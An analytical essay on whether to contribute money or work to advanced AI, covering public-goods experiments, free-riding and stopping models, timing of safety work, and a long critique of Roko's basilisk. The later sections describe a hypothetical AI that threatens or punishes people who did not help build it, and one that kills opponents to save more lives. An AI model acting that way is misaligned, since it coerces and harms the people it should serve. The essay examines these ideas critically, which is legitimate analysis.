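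*Provision of Step-Level Public Goods with Uncertain Provision Threshold and Continuous Contribution* (Suleiman, Budescu and Rapoport, 2001) reports another experiment, in which people chose how much to give. According to McBride, earlier experiments of this kind also used groups of five. Uncertainty about the threshold increased contributions when the average threshold was low. Contributions fell when the average was high, but the drop could have been due to chance. A model of people cooperating by rules of fairness fitted the results better than one of individuals maximising their own expected utility.

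Uncertainty did more damage in an experiment with 180 students in Magdeburg. For *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (2014), Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues put the students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left. A third of the students knew the threshold was €120. Another third knew it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. For the rest, a student who didn't know the purpose of the task had set the probabilities, and nobody else knew what they were.

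| What the group knew | Average group total | Smallest and largest totals | Groups giving at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold | €121.20 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the probabilities | €101.40 | €58 and €122 | 2 of 10 |
| Neither | €83.00 | €26 and €118 | 0 of 10 |

If the students who knew only the probabilities had been selfish, they should have given at most €40 as a group. They gave very close to €100, the best amount for the group. Even €100 had only a 46% chance of being enough, so uncertainty would have made failure common however well they cooperated.

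Nobody knows the probabilities for advanced AI either, so the closest comparison is with the groups that knew neither the threshold nor its probabilities. Their members could propose a target before they paid anything, but Dannenberg and colleagues found that these proposals were a poor predictor of what the groups would give. First-round payments were a much better one. The group that gave €26 in total had given €6 in the first round, and the one that gave €118 had given €14. Some of this difference may reflect how generous the members were to begin with, but 40% of these students said they had given less than planned because the others gave little, compared with 3% of those who knew the threshold. Early gifts that others can see may therefore achieve more than promises, though six students who watch each other's payments are a poor model of thousands of strangers.

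### "Someone else will do it anyway"

The 40-year-old might think that somebody else will contribute if she doesn't. But if everyone in a threshold project thinks this way, too few people may contribute. Nöldeke and Peña study equilibria in which everyone contributes with the same probability. Suppose the project needs six contributors, and contributing costs a fifth of the benefit. As the group grows, each member becomes less likely to contribute, and the project becomes less likely to succeed. In a group of more than 22, the only equilibrium of this kind is the one where nobody contributes. If the cost is instead below about 17.5% of the benefit, their formula gives some chance of success in a group of any size.

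In that model, people can't agree on who will do what, or step in when someone drops out, but an employer with an empty post can advertise it again. Suppose a candidate would do 100 units of useful work a year in a research post at an AI organisation, and that if she turned it down, the employer would have an 80% chance of finding someone who would do 90. By taking the post, she adds an average of 100 − 0.8 × 90 = 28 units a year to the organisation's output. If the replacement would have done 130 units, she reduces that output by an average of 4 units a year.

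Her effect on the field also depends on what the person she displaces does instead. If he would otherwise have done the 90 units and now does 50 at another AI organisation, she should add 0.8 × 50, or 40, to the 28. The field gains 68 units, so in the model with an unknown threshold, her chance of being pivotal is 68/M, not the 100/M calculated from her output alone. If he leaves AI to become a dentist, her chance is 28/M.

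A donor can displace another donor in the same way. Suppose a foundation responds to her $10,000 gift by cutting its own grant to the same organisation by $7,000. The organisation gains only $3,000, and the foundation has $7,000 to spend elsewhere. If the foundation gives that money to another AI project, the field still gains all $10,000, but if it gives the money to a hospital, she has in effect given $3,000 to AI and $7,000 to the hospital. Before she gives, she can ask the organisation what it would have to drop without her money, and whether a larger donor has agreed to cover any shortfall.

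People can also respond by giving more. If a visible gift persuades others to give an extra 50 cents for every dollar, as the results in Magdeburg suggest it might, her $10,000 raises total donations by $15,000.

### Where the threshold model fits AI badly

The model assumes a single fund, but several companies are trying to build advanced AI. Suppose one has done 60 units of work and another 40, both face the same unknown threshold, and they share nothing. A unit given to the smaller company makes no difference, because the larger one has already passed any threshold the smaller could reach with it. If the companies learn from each other's discoveries, a unit given to either can help. A gift to one company might also provoke the other into spending more, which would increase the gift's effect on when advanced AI arrives but could make the resulting AI less safe.

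Contributors in the model also receive only the shared benefit, whereas investors and employees expect profits and salaries. A company can therefore reach the threshold without altruists, and an altruist's gift is then much less likely to be pivotal than it would seem from the number of unpaid contributors. The 40-year-old could invest instead, but if she buys existing shares from another investor, the company receives none of her money.

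Some people expect AI to harm them and may spend money to slow it down. Palfrey and Rosenthal's model doesn't include such people, because everybody in it wants the public good. A campaign against AI could raise the threshold or cancel some contributions, so one more dollar for the project might only offset a dollar from its opponents.

AI also improves gradually, and people benefit from it long before it can do all intellectual work. *Binary participation and incremental provision of public goods* extends Palfrey and Rosenthal's model to goods that improve with each contribution, though each adds less than the one before. A contributor to such a good doesn't risk wasting her contribution if too few others give. She may still prefer to let others contribute, because her share of the benefit she adds can be smaller than what she gives up.

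For someone who maximises expected value, a contribution can be worth the same whether progress is gradual or depends on reaching a threshold. If each of M units adds V/M to the value of AI, a unit is worth as much as a 1/M chance of gaining V. A cautious donor may still prefer a gradual project, where her $10,000 buys a small improvement, to a threshold project, where it will almost certainly buy nothing.

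## Whether to contribute now, later or not at all

In the threshold models, each person decides once whether to contribute, but someone who gives years of work can decide again every month. She can give up, wait for others to make progress, or train first and start later, and what she learns should affect her choice.

### One person and a project that may be impossible

Suppose a researcher works alone on a project that may be impossible. If it is feasible, she succeeds at a constant rate a, so that she can expect one success for every 1/a years of full-time work. Each year of failure should make her less confident that the project is feasible, because failure is certain if it is impossible but only likely if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, her belief after t years without success is

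q_t = q0e^(−at) / (1 − q0 + q0e^(−at)),

where q0 is the belief she started with.

Suppose a contributor starts out believing there is a 0.5 chance that the project is feasible, and that a feasible project has a constant success rate, a, of 0.1 a year. The chance that a feasible project is still unfinished after ten years is e^(−1), or 0.37. The chance that the project is feasible and unfinished is therefore 0.5 × 0.37 = 0.18, and the chance that it is impossible is 0.5. If the project is unfinished after ten years, her estimate that it is feasible falls to 0.18/0.68, or about 0.27. If it is unfinished after 20 years, her estimate falls to 0.12. Someone who started at 0.95 would still be at 0.87 after ten years.

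In a short time dt, she gives up c dt, where c is now the cost of a year's work, and has a chance qa dt of gaining V. She should therefore continue while qaV is greater than c, and stop when

q = c/(aV).

Klein, Marlats and Ménager (2026), in *Racing with a rearview mirror*, find the same stopping point for research whose results are known at once. If success is worth 50 times what a year of work costs a researcher, she should stop when her belief falls to 1/(0.1 × 50) = 0.2. Starting from a belief of 0.5, she reaches that point after 13.9 years and has a 37.5% chance of succeeding before then. Starting from 0.8, she should be willing to work for 27.7 years, with a 75% chance of success. If her initial belief is 0.15, she shouldn't start.

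The years she has already spent matter only because they have lowered q. Once q is below 0.2, she has no reason to continue just to find out whether the project is feasible, because she can find out only by succeeding, and success ends the project. Persistence can be worth more when one success leads to others. *Learning, Experimentation and Information Design* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) surveys models in which a successful method keeps producing benefits. In those models, a person should continue for a while after the immediate expected benefit of another hour no longer justifies the work, because a success would show that the method works and is worth using again.

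The formula for the chance of seeing AI in one lifetime kept q fixed at 0.8, with a median wait of 24 years. But in a large field, everyone's failures count as evidence, so q should fall to 0.67 if 24 years pass without advanced AI. If others would eventually succeed without the researcher, V is only the value of succeeding earlier.

### Partners who wait for one another

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, the researcher has partners, and the project may still be impossible. Each partner bears the burden of their own effort and can't see how hard the others are working, but they all know immediately when one of them succeeds, and each then receives the same prize. Hörner and Skrzypacz compare them to co-authors in different cities who share a Dropbox folder.

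Free-riding makes each of them work less, and it also makes them put work off. Suppose one partner could do an hour's work today or tomorrow. Waiting delays a possible prize, which costs her the discount rate ρ times the net gain from working, aqV − c. But if a partner succeeds in the meantime, she never has to do the hour at all, which saves her c. With n partners who each work a share u of full time, she is indifferent between today and tomorrow when

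ρ(aqV − c) = c × aq(n − 1)u.

If the others worked harder than this, she would wait for them, and if they worked less, she would do the hour today. Each partner's effort therefore settles at

u = ρ(aqV − c) / [aqc(n − 1)],

unless that is more than full time. The table uses the same a, V and c as before and a discount rate of 3%.

| Belief that the project is feasible | One person alone | Two partners, total | Three partners, total | Ten partners, total |
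|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.80 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(The figures are full-time workers.)

Bonatti and Hörner find that a larger team takes longer to succeed, if it ever does. Ten partners together do less work than two, because each has more colleagues who might do the work instead.

People work less and less but never stop entirely. If everyone gave up at a belief of 0.25, any one person would gain by going back to work. But as belief approaches 0.2, the gain from working shrinks to almost nothing, so even a slight chance that a colleague will succeed first is enough reason to wait. Belief therefore falls ever more slowly towards 0.2 without reaching it.

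A lone worker also stops when belief falls to 0.2, although the team's success would benefit ten people instead of one. If the ten counted one another's benefits, they would continue until belief fell to 0.02, raising their chance of eventual success from 37.5% to 49%.

In this model, partners work less if they can watch one another. When they see that one of them has been idle, they can blame the lack of success partly on her idleness instead of on the project. They stay more hopeful and work harder later, which rewards her for shirking. Hörner and Skrzypacz report the opposite for projects in which the only possible news is bad, such as testing a machine for a dangerous fault. Each month of testing without a fault makes everyone more confident, so a colleague's idleness leaves the others more doubtful and less willing to work.

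Seeing others pay seemed to encourage students to give in the Magdeburg experiment, but they knew that enough money would prevent the loss. A visible gift to an AI project may likewise encourage people who doubt that others will help, but it may do little for people who doubt that anyone can build the AI.

### Deadlines

Deadlines discourage partners from postponing work, according to Bonatti and Hörner. A partner can postpone an hour's work only if she has a free hour later, and she won't have one if she and her colleagues are going to work full time until the project closes.

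With the figures above, ten partners would all work full time if the project had a deadline of just under a year. They would do 9.7 person-years of work, which would take them about 13 years without a deadline. But their chance of ever succeeding would fall from 37.5% to 31%, because they would have to stop while their belief was still about 0.28. Each of them would then gain by carrying on, so the deadline works only if they can't extend it.

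An onlooker who hopes to live to see the result benefits more from this deadline if she is older. If she has ten expected years left and a constant death rate, the deadline raises her chance of seeing a success from 21% to 30%. With 40 expected years left, her chance stays at about 31%, because the earlier date and the lower chance of success cancel out.

Nobody can extend a human lifetime, but it isn't an ideal deadline for a joint project because the partners don't share it. If the 40-year-old wants AI for her own sake, her yearly chance of death gives her the same reason to hurry as a higher discount rate would. If she expects to live 40 more years, that chance adds 2.5 percentage points to a discount rate of 3%. But if a woman of 70 is working hard because she has little time left, her 25-year-old colleagues have more reason to wait for her to finish.

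If she wants AI for other people's sake, its value doesn't end when she dies. She can work on it only while she is alive, but she can leave her savings to the project.

### When progress is visible

In the models so far, nobody learns anything encouraging until the project succeeds, but real projects usually pass milestones on the way. Moroni (2014), in *Experimentation in Organizations*, models a manager who hires a team to reach several milestones, any of which may be impossible. Workers become less confident while they are stuck on a milestone and more confident when somebody reaches it.

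Suppose a project depends on two milestones, each with an independent 50% chance of being feasible. The project then has a 25% chance of being feasible. If the team does enough work on the first milestone to expect one success if it is feasible, but fails, that milestone's chance of being feasible falls to 27% and the project's falls to 13%. If someone then reaches the milestone, the project's chance rises to 50%. Progress through milestones like these may explain why so few AI researchers now call human-level AI impossible, even though nobody has built it after decades of trying.

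The manager has to offer a larger payment for success as belief falls. To persuade a worker to continue, the manager must offer at least c/(qa), which is 20 years' pay when belief is 0.5 and 37 years' pay when it is 0.27. But workers who expect the payment to rise may wait for it, so the manager must pay them extra not to procrastinate and ends up paying for less research than would be best overall.

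In the early stages, workers have another reason to wait. If a colleague reaches the first milestone, workers who waited can still collect the extra pay offered in the next stage. When preventing this is costly and the project isn't very valuable, Moroni finds that the manager should start with a small team and leave other workers idle until someone reaches the milestone. The manager should also reward early success with a larger role in the next stage before offering a bonus, because a larger role also gets more work done.

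The 40-year-old could likewise keep her savings until an AI project has passed a difficult test. She would avoid paying for projects that fail it, but she wouldn't help any project pass. Waiting is a better choice if the early work already has enough money.

Lack of success isn't always discouraging. Külpmann (2025), in *Projects with uncertain requirements and deadlines*, studies teams that don't know how much work a project needs. The effect of unsuccessful work depends on whether it makes the next unit of work more or less likely to finish the project. An earlier version, Külpmann (2015), in *Procrastination and Projects*, gives everyday examples. Someone trying to force a door has the same chance of success with every push. Someone looking for lost keys in the most likely places first has a falling chance. Someone moving a heavy object has a rising chance, because every metre brings the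 end closer.

In Bonatti and Hörner's model, the chance that the next unit of work completes the project falls with each failure, but for some other projects that may be impossible, it rises. One example is a project that has a 50% chance of being feasible and, if feasible, is equally likely to need any number of units of work from 1 to 100.

| Units done without success | Belief that the project is feasible | Chance that the next unit finishes it |
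|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50% |
| 50 | 33% | 0.67% |
| 90 | 9% | 0.91% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% |

After 90 units, the project is probably impossible, yet the next unit is almost twice as likely to finish it as the first one was. The stopping rule still applies, but here a rises faster than q falls instead of staying constant. A contributor who looked only at q would give up when she should be most willing to continue.

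When the chance rises with past work, each person's effort makes the others' later effort more productive, which partly offsets free-riding. Külpmann therefore recommends larger teams for such projects and smaller teams for projects where the chance falls. He also suggests dividing a discouraging project into smaller parts that the team can clearly achieve.

His teams always work harder as the deadline approaches, because he assumes that intense work is disproportionately tiring, which makes it best to spread effort out. A moderate pace makes sense while the project might still turn out to be easy, but a team that hasn't succeeded near the deadline has to fit the remaining work into less time. A team that perfectly served its members' common interest would also speed up at the end, so a late rush doesn't prove that anyone was lazy.

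### When results come years after the work

A donor may also have to wait for the results of work that others have already done. Klein and colleagues use the example of the search for planets around other stars. A doctoral student considering the search in the early 1980s had to worry that such planets might not exist, or that a rival team was about to find one. By 1992, when Didier Queloz started his doctorate, a decade of failure had made success look less likely, but it had also discouraged many rivals. He joined the search, and in 1995 he and Michel Mayor announced the discovery that later won them a Nobel Prize.

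In the model, investors arrive one after another, and each chooses once how much to invest. Results come after a fixed delay, and only the first success earns the prize. Investing is attractive if the project is probably feasible and no earlier investment still awaiting results is likely to succeed first.

Their numerical example shows why investment stops and restarts. The lag is one unit of time, a full investment costs 0.2, the prize is 1, and a feasible project succeeds at a rate of 0.7. Even without rivals, investors must believe the project has at least a 0.29 probability of being feasible. If they start at 0.4, they invest fully for about the first 48% of the lag. By then so many investments are awaiting results that newcomers stay out, although nobody has become less confident that the project is feasible. When the first results come in as failures, the number of rivals who might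 still win begins to fall, and newcomers start investing again at 40% of the original level. Investment then keeps stopping and restarting at lower and lower levels. If investors start at 0.9, investment declines without breaks.

A break in investment is therefore weak evidence that people have lost faith in a project. Those who resume investing after a break can even be more pessimistic about the project than those who did not invest during the break.

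A donor who wants the shared benefit doesn't mind if someone else succeeds first, but she doesn't want to pay for work that a pending success would make unnecessary. Klein and colleagues consider a single funding agency that gains from any success. It should spend less while many results are outstanding and more again if they are failures. Competing investors would spend the same total amount as the agency, but too much of it early, because each has only one chance to invest.

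A lag also raises the stopping point, because a later prize is worth less. With a discount rate ρ and a lag of Δ years, the stopping point is

q = [c/(aV)] × e^(ρΔ).

If the 40-year-old wants to see the result herself, she should add her death rate to the discount rate ρ. Suppose results take ten years and she doesn't otherwise discount the future. With 40 expected years left, a stopping point of 0.2 rises to 0.26. With ten, it rises to 0.54, so a belief of 0.5 no longer justifies starting, though it would justify nearly 14 years of work if the stopping point were still 0.2.

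### Whether to act early or prepare

Someone who delays contributing leaves work to others in the meantime, but can also use the time to become more useful. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord asked when work to prevent human extinction and similar disasters does the most good. His essay is about making AI safer rather than helping to create it.

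His main reason for delay is what he calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer might find that the danger came from another kind, that new laws would have helped more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway.

Other kinds of work are better done early. People working on the wrong problem should find out as soon as possible. Someone who plans to get a degree has longer to use it if she studies first. An hour spent recruiting early might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, and extra people can't complete them all at once. Ord was least sure how much this last point mattered.

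He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on recruitment or strategy might be worth ten times as much. These were rough guesses, and he accepted that some early research was needed to test whether the danger was real and to attract serious researchers.

Based on the forecasts of the time, he expected most of the risk from AI to lie 25 to 35 years ahead, so he recommended a decade of strategy, training and recruitment, followed by more direct research. That decade is over and forecasts have moved earlier, so the same reasoning now supports direct work more than it did when he wrote.

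### Which date to plan for

Someone who plans to train for six years is assuming that six years are available. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued that people should stop planning around one predicted date. His median estimate for AI powerful enough to transform the world was 2038, but his 80% range ran from three to a hundred years away, so planning only for 2038 would ignore most of the dates Ord considers plausible.

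A better method is to compare the expected value of each plan across all the possible arrival dates. Suppose the 40-year-old thinks there is a 25% chance that advanced AI arrives in 2030 and a 75% chance that it arrives in 2050. She can start work on AI safety now or train for six years first. If AI arrives in 2030, few people will have worked on safety, so her help will matter a great deal, but only if she has already started. The units in the table are arbitrary.

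| Plan | Achieved if AI arrives in 2030 | Achieved if AI arrives in 2050 | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start now | 40 | 10 | 17.5 |
| Train for six years first | 0 | 18 | 13.5 |

She should start now, even though AI is only a third as likely to come early as late. Starting now gains her 40 units if AI comes early and loses her 8 if it comes late, so it is the better plan whenever the early date has a probability above 8/48, or about 17%. Her choice depends on the probabilities and on the difference between the plans at each date, so it would be the same if she could achieve 1,000 more units in 2050 under either plan.

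A late date can determine the best plan in the same way, even if it is less likely than an early one. Suppose training would let her found a new field of research and achieve 100 units instead of 18 by 2050. She should then train first even if she thinks there is a 60% chance that AI arrives in 2030, because training has an expected total of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units and starting now has 28.

She may be able to switch plans later. In the original example, she could start now and begin training in 2030 if AI hasn't arrived. If she would still achieve 16 units by 2050, her expected total is 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 16 = 22, which is better than either plan in the table. If she trains first and AI arrives in 2030, she can't switch.

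Ord applies this reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within that time at one in five, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to have an effect, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for the chance that AI arrives first. He recommends that governments and universities prepare more for an early arrival, but suspects that people who already work on AI risk give too little attention to projects that need five years or more.

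*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, describes a common planning mistake, which is to choose the plan that minimises regret instead of the one with the most impact. An author whose book came out too late might regret writing it, even if writing it was a good choice.

How much weight to give each date also depends on what a person has to offer. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It argues that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future that follows is likely to be good. This is a reply to people who often argue that work aimed at the earliest date matters most, because a takeover is more likely then and fewer people are working to prevent it. The paper's two forecasters both thought the future after an averted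 takeover would be best if automation came in 2035. They thought a very early date made a few people more likely to seize power, and a very late one gave authoritarian countries more influence.

Forethought estimates that preventing a takeover is worth 29% or 54% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. If the two dates are equally likely, someone should therefore give more weight to 2027 only if she could reduce the risk by that much more in the 2027 case. Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start immediately probably could, but donors probably couldn't, because new organisations need time to hire people and use large sums well. It tentatively favours dates around 2045 for work to improve the world after a takeover has been avoided.

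The forecasters produced these figures by combining their own guesses about matters such as war and the concentration of power, and said that a different date could have come out best if they had made the estimates on another day. The distinction between workers and donors is more useful to the 40-year-old because it doesn't depend on the exact percentages. If she already has the right skills, she may do best to plan her career around an early date and her savings around a later one.

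If she waits five years to give the $10,000 to safety work, there is, by Ord's estimate, a one-in-five chance that AI arrives first and makes the gift useless. Her investment must grow by a quarter to make up for that risk, which takes a return of about 4.6% a year after inflation. At 3%, the expected value of her gift would be about 93% of what it is today, unless she uses the five years to find a project that does more with each dollar.

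## Rewards and punishments from the AI itself

The 40-year-old might also give because she expects the AI to reward people who helped create it, or to punish people who didn't. Under the rule p(R + D) > c, this can justify giving even if her help doesn't affect whether the AI arrives. But the rule takes R and D as given. If an employer promises her shares, a court will enforce the contract. A future AI has promised her nothing, so she needs some other reason to think it would treat helpers differently.

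### What Roko argued

Roko posted his argument on LessWrong on 23 July 2010, the day after his post about the altruist's burden. He imagined a superintelligence that had turned out well and acted on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. Yudkowsky called this standard "coherent extrapolated volition". Such an AI could prevent a great many deaths, so more people would die for each day it was delayed.

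Roko suggested that the AI might therefore have committed itself to punishing anyone who knew about the risks to humanity's survival but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. Donors who foresaw the punishment would give more, which would make the good outcome more likely. People who had never heard of the problem would be safe, because a threat can't influence someone who doesn't know about it. According to RationalWiki, which quotes the deleted post, Roko thought the less generous half of donors might end up in a "living hell" while people who had ignored the problem enjoyed themselves.

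He also proposed that a donor could escape punishment for the price of a lottery ticket, if she firmly intended to give away the winnings. On one interpretation of quantum mechanics, everything that can happen does happen in some branch of the universe, so she would win in some branch and keep her side of the bargain there.

Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) points out that Roko was arguing against building such an AI. Many retellings instead describe his argument as an appeal for donations. When a commenter told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute that hoped to build the AI, not more money, he replied that he was on the side of the mob.

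### The ban

Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post within hours and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. Roko had mentioned that the idea had given one person at the institute terrible nightmares. In a 2014 explanation quoted in LessWrong's article on the affair, Yudkowsky said he had never believed that Roko's AI would behave as described. He feared that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he thought nobody could benefit from reading about the idea.

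The ban made the idea famous. Most LessWrong users had rejected the argument at once, but outsiders assumed that Yudkowsky had suppressed it because the users believed it. The users couldn't easily correct them while the ban lasted. Yudkowsky later called the deletion "a huge mistake".

### Newcomb's problem

Roko's argument depends on how one agent should act when another can predict its choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and a closed box. She may take both boxes or only the closed one. Before she chooses, a predictor puts $1 million in the closed box if it predicts that she will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

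Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes. The money is already in the closed box or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking the other box too. But if the predictor is right 90% of the time, players who take both usually find the closed box empty and get $101,000 on average, while players who take only the closed box get $900,000. Taking only the closed box has the higher average whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

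Under Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, the player should take one box. The predictor predicted her choice by working out where her reasoning would lead, so the prediction and the choice both result from the same reasoning. She should therefore choose as if she were deciding both.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) applies the same idea to two identical programs that can't communicate. Each must cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Under causal decision theory, each program should defect, because defecting gains it 1 whatever the other does. But identical programs will make the same choice, so each gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is still better if the other program makes the same choice only 90% of the time, with an average payoff of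 1.8, compared with 1.2 for defecting.

Roko applied this to two agents who live at different times. LessWrong's article calls the earlier one Alice and the later one Bob. Alice knows exactly how Bob's program works, so she can see that Bob will treat her well if she leaves him a large sum of money and badly if she doesn't. If she is certain that Bob will exist, she has a reason to pay him, although he can't yet do anything to her. The 40-year-old would be Alice and the AI Bob.

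### Whether the AI would gain anything by punishing

If the AI arrives in 2050, punishing Alice for keeping her savings in 2026 would use up resources and couldn't change what she did 24 years earlier. Yudkowsky calls this the most obvious obstacle to the basilisk. An AI that followed causal decision theory wouldn't punish her, and Alice would know that if she could read its program.

An AI that followed a timeless theory might also consider which policy would have served it best. A policy of punishing people who didn't help might have brought it more help if those people had foreseen it. Yudkowsky accepts that the obvious objection is weaker against such an AI. Anyone who thinks the two identical programs should cooperate has rejected the reasoning behind that objection.

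A commenter on the old LessWrong wiki suggests a motive that involves no strange decision theory. An AI that wanted to save as many lives as possible might attack people who were still opposing it. In the commenter's example, some people resist a self-driving system that would save more than 600,000 lives a year. The AI might kill 100,000 opponents a year and still save half a million lives on balance. This is a serious worry about how to design an AI, but the motive applies to people who are in the AI's way in 2050, not to a woman who merely kept her savings in 2026.

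Rewards have the same weakness as punishments. Once a donor has given her money, the AI gains nothing more by rewarding her. A new government that gives jobs to its supporters needs staff, and a company that pays bonuses wants its employees to work hard the next year too. An AI that no longer needed people's help would have neither reason to reward her.

### Threats against people who refuse

Even a timeless AI gains from a threat only if somebody gives in to it. Soares and Fallenstein show why with a case they call Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will cost him and a rich AI agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million within a day. He can predict what the agent would do, and he will release the virus only if he is sure the agent will pay.

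Once the researcher has released the virus, an agent that follows causal decision theory will pay, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus. He would not release it if the agent were certain to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should choose a policy covering every situation it might face, and follow it even after the virus is out.

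Yudkowsky gives similar advice about acausal threats, which work only through each side's predictions of the other. He would accept deals that benefit both sides and ignore blackmail. A person doesn't have to refuse every time, though. He imagines two people dividing $10, where one demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. If the other agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6, the person making the demand gets slightly less than $5 on average and would have done better to ask for a fair half.

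The 40-year-old can adopt the same policy, but it protects her fully only if the AI can tell that she would have refused under any threat. An AI that couldn't tell might punish everyone who didn't help, to keep the threat believable for people who would yield. Suppose the AI loses a tenth as much by punishing one person as it gains from one more helper. Punishing everyone who doesn't help then benefits the AI if more than one person in 11 would yield, so a refuser is safer when most other people refuse too.

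Some LessWrong users think a version of the basilisk might survive these objections. One notes that many people remain frightened after hearing every counterargument, so a threat would probably influence somebody. The user also worries that a person may learn about refusing the threat only after thinking about the basilisk, when it is too late to commit to refusing in advance.

Soares and Fallenstein's second case, Retro Blackmail, bears on whether it is too late. This time the researcher predicts what the agent will do from a copy of its original program. The agent learns of the danger after the researcher has taken the copy, but it can still rewrite itself so that it would never pay. A causal agent sees no point in doing so, because that can't change what the old copy would do. It might even spend up to $49 million to avoid being rewritten. The researcher works this out from the copy and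 releases the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein want a theory that would let the agent reason differently. The old copy thinks as the agent does, so if the agent now decides to commit to refusing, a prediction based on the copy will include that decision. By this reasoning, it isn't too late for someone who has already read about the basilisk to commit to refusing. The worry that it is too late comes from causal decision theory, and an AI that followed causal decision theory would have no reason to punish her.

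A gap remains because the AI and the person could follow different theories. Someone who reasoned causally and was sure that a timeless AI would punish her might well give in, and that would make her worth threatening. Nobody has proved that the timeless theories are safe from blackmail, and the theories are unfinished. Soares and Fallenstein say that there is not yet a fully satisfactory account of how to reason about what would follow if a program gave a different output.

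### What each side can know about the other

Alice could read Bob's program, but nobody can read the program of an AI that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky thinks no one on Earth, himself included, knows enough to be blackmailed in this way even if they tried.

The AI would be best off if people believed its threat and it then didn't spend effort carrying it out. It has a reason to follow through only if people could have told in advance whether it would punish them or only seemed likely to. The 40-year-old can't tell, so she would make the same decision to give or keep her money either way, and the AI would lose nothing by leaving her alone.

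Defenders of the argument answer that she doesn't need to understand the whole machine, only the short piece of reasoning that leads it to punish, which a person can follow. But she can't tell from that reasoning whether the AI would act on it or later find a reason to drop it, because that depends on the rest of the machine, which she can't predict.

The AI would have much less trouble finding out about her. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Roko's Basilisk* imagines an AI in 2040 that searches historical records to learn who supported its creation. It could punish her in 2040 for what the records show she did earlier, so it wouldn't need to reach back through time, as some objectors assume. But this doesn't give the AI a motive to punish her. The blog post suggests that an AI built to protect itself might reward those who helped it rise and penalise those who opposed or neglected it, but it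 would have much more reason to penalise active opponents than people who did nothing.

If she dies before the AI arrives, it can only punish a copy of her. RationalWiki objects that the data needed for an accurate copy would no longer exist, and that the threat means nothing to people who don't regard a copy as themselves. The probability she should use in the rule depends on whether she cares what happens to a copy. If she doesn't, she should use her chance of living to see advanced AI, which was 43% in the earlier illustration, rather than the 80% chance that people would ever build it.

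### Rival AIs

The basilisk is only one of many AIs that somebody might build. Another might punish the people who had helped the basilisk, perhaps because the two had opposite aims. Let p_A be the chance of an AI that favours its helpers and p_B the chance of a rival that punishes those same people and rewards everyone who stayed out. Helping the first AI then pays only if

p_A(R_A + D_A) − p_B(R_B + D_B) > c.

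Suppose each AI's reward and punishment add up to 20 times the cost of helping. If the first AI has a 6% chance of existing and has no rival, the expected benefit of helping it is 1.2 times the cost. If a rival has a 2% chance of existing, the expected benefit falls to 0.8 times the cost, so helping is not worth the money.

*Moreover so much more than what could exist does*, a LessWrong discussion, calls such a rival the Hobgoblin and concludes that the basilisk deserves no more thought than any other possible future. Defenders reply that the possibilities needn't cancel out, because an AI that punishes people for not helping seems a more natural idea than one that punishes them for helping, and far more people have heard of it. They are right that p_A and p_B needn't be equal. But an idea's fame in 2026 is weak evidence about what a superintelligence will do, and she would have to be confident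 about the difference between two probabilities that she can hardly estimate.

The same discussion also claims that there is no point in cooperating with the basilisk if it is certain to come. This is wrong if the AI would reward or punish people, because the expected reward for helping is highest when the AI is certain to come.

Rival AIs might also compete for help. One LessWrong user argues that people would sooner support an AI that offered a large reward than one that only threatened them. A third AI could offer the same reward for a much smaller contribution, and a fourth could also drop the punishment. If help decides which AI gets built, an AI that asked for only a cent and punished nobody would win. These offers are no easier to believe than the original threat, because none of these AIs exists yet.

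### Rewards that law or design enforces

An investor in an AI company also expects a reward from a future AI. Her reward is credible because people other than the AI enforce it, so she doesn't have to guess how the AI will reason. If the AI makes money for the company, she is legally entitled to a share, and a court can order the company to pay.

The probability in the rule is then the chance that her own company succeeds. Suppose there is a 43% chance that somebody creates advanced AI in her lifetime, and a one in five chance that, if somebody does, it is her company. Her company then has an 8.6% chance of succeeding, so if the shares would otherwise be worthless, success has to make them worth more than 11.6 times what she paid for her to expect a profit. Unlike a helper of the basilisk, she can sell earlier if the price rises. But an AI powerful enough to transform the economy might leave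 courts unable to enforce anything, a risk that ordinary investors rarely consider.

The law rewards an investor for owning shares, whether or not her money helped. Someone who buys shares from another investor gets the same payout as someone who funded the company directly, so a person who wants only the reward can get it without contributing.

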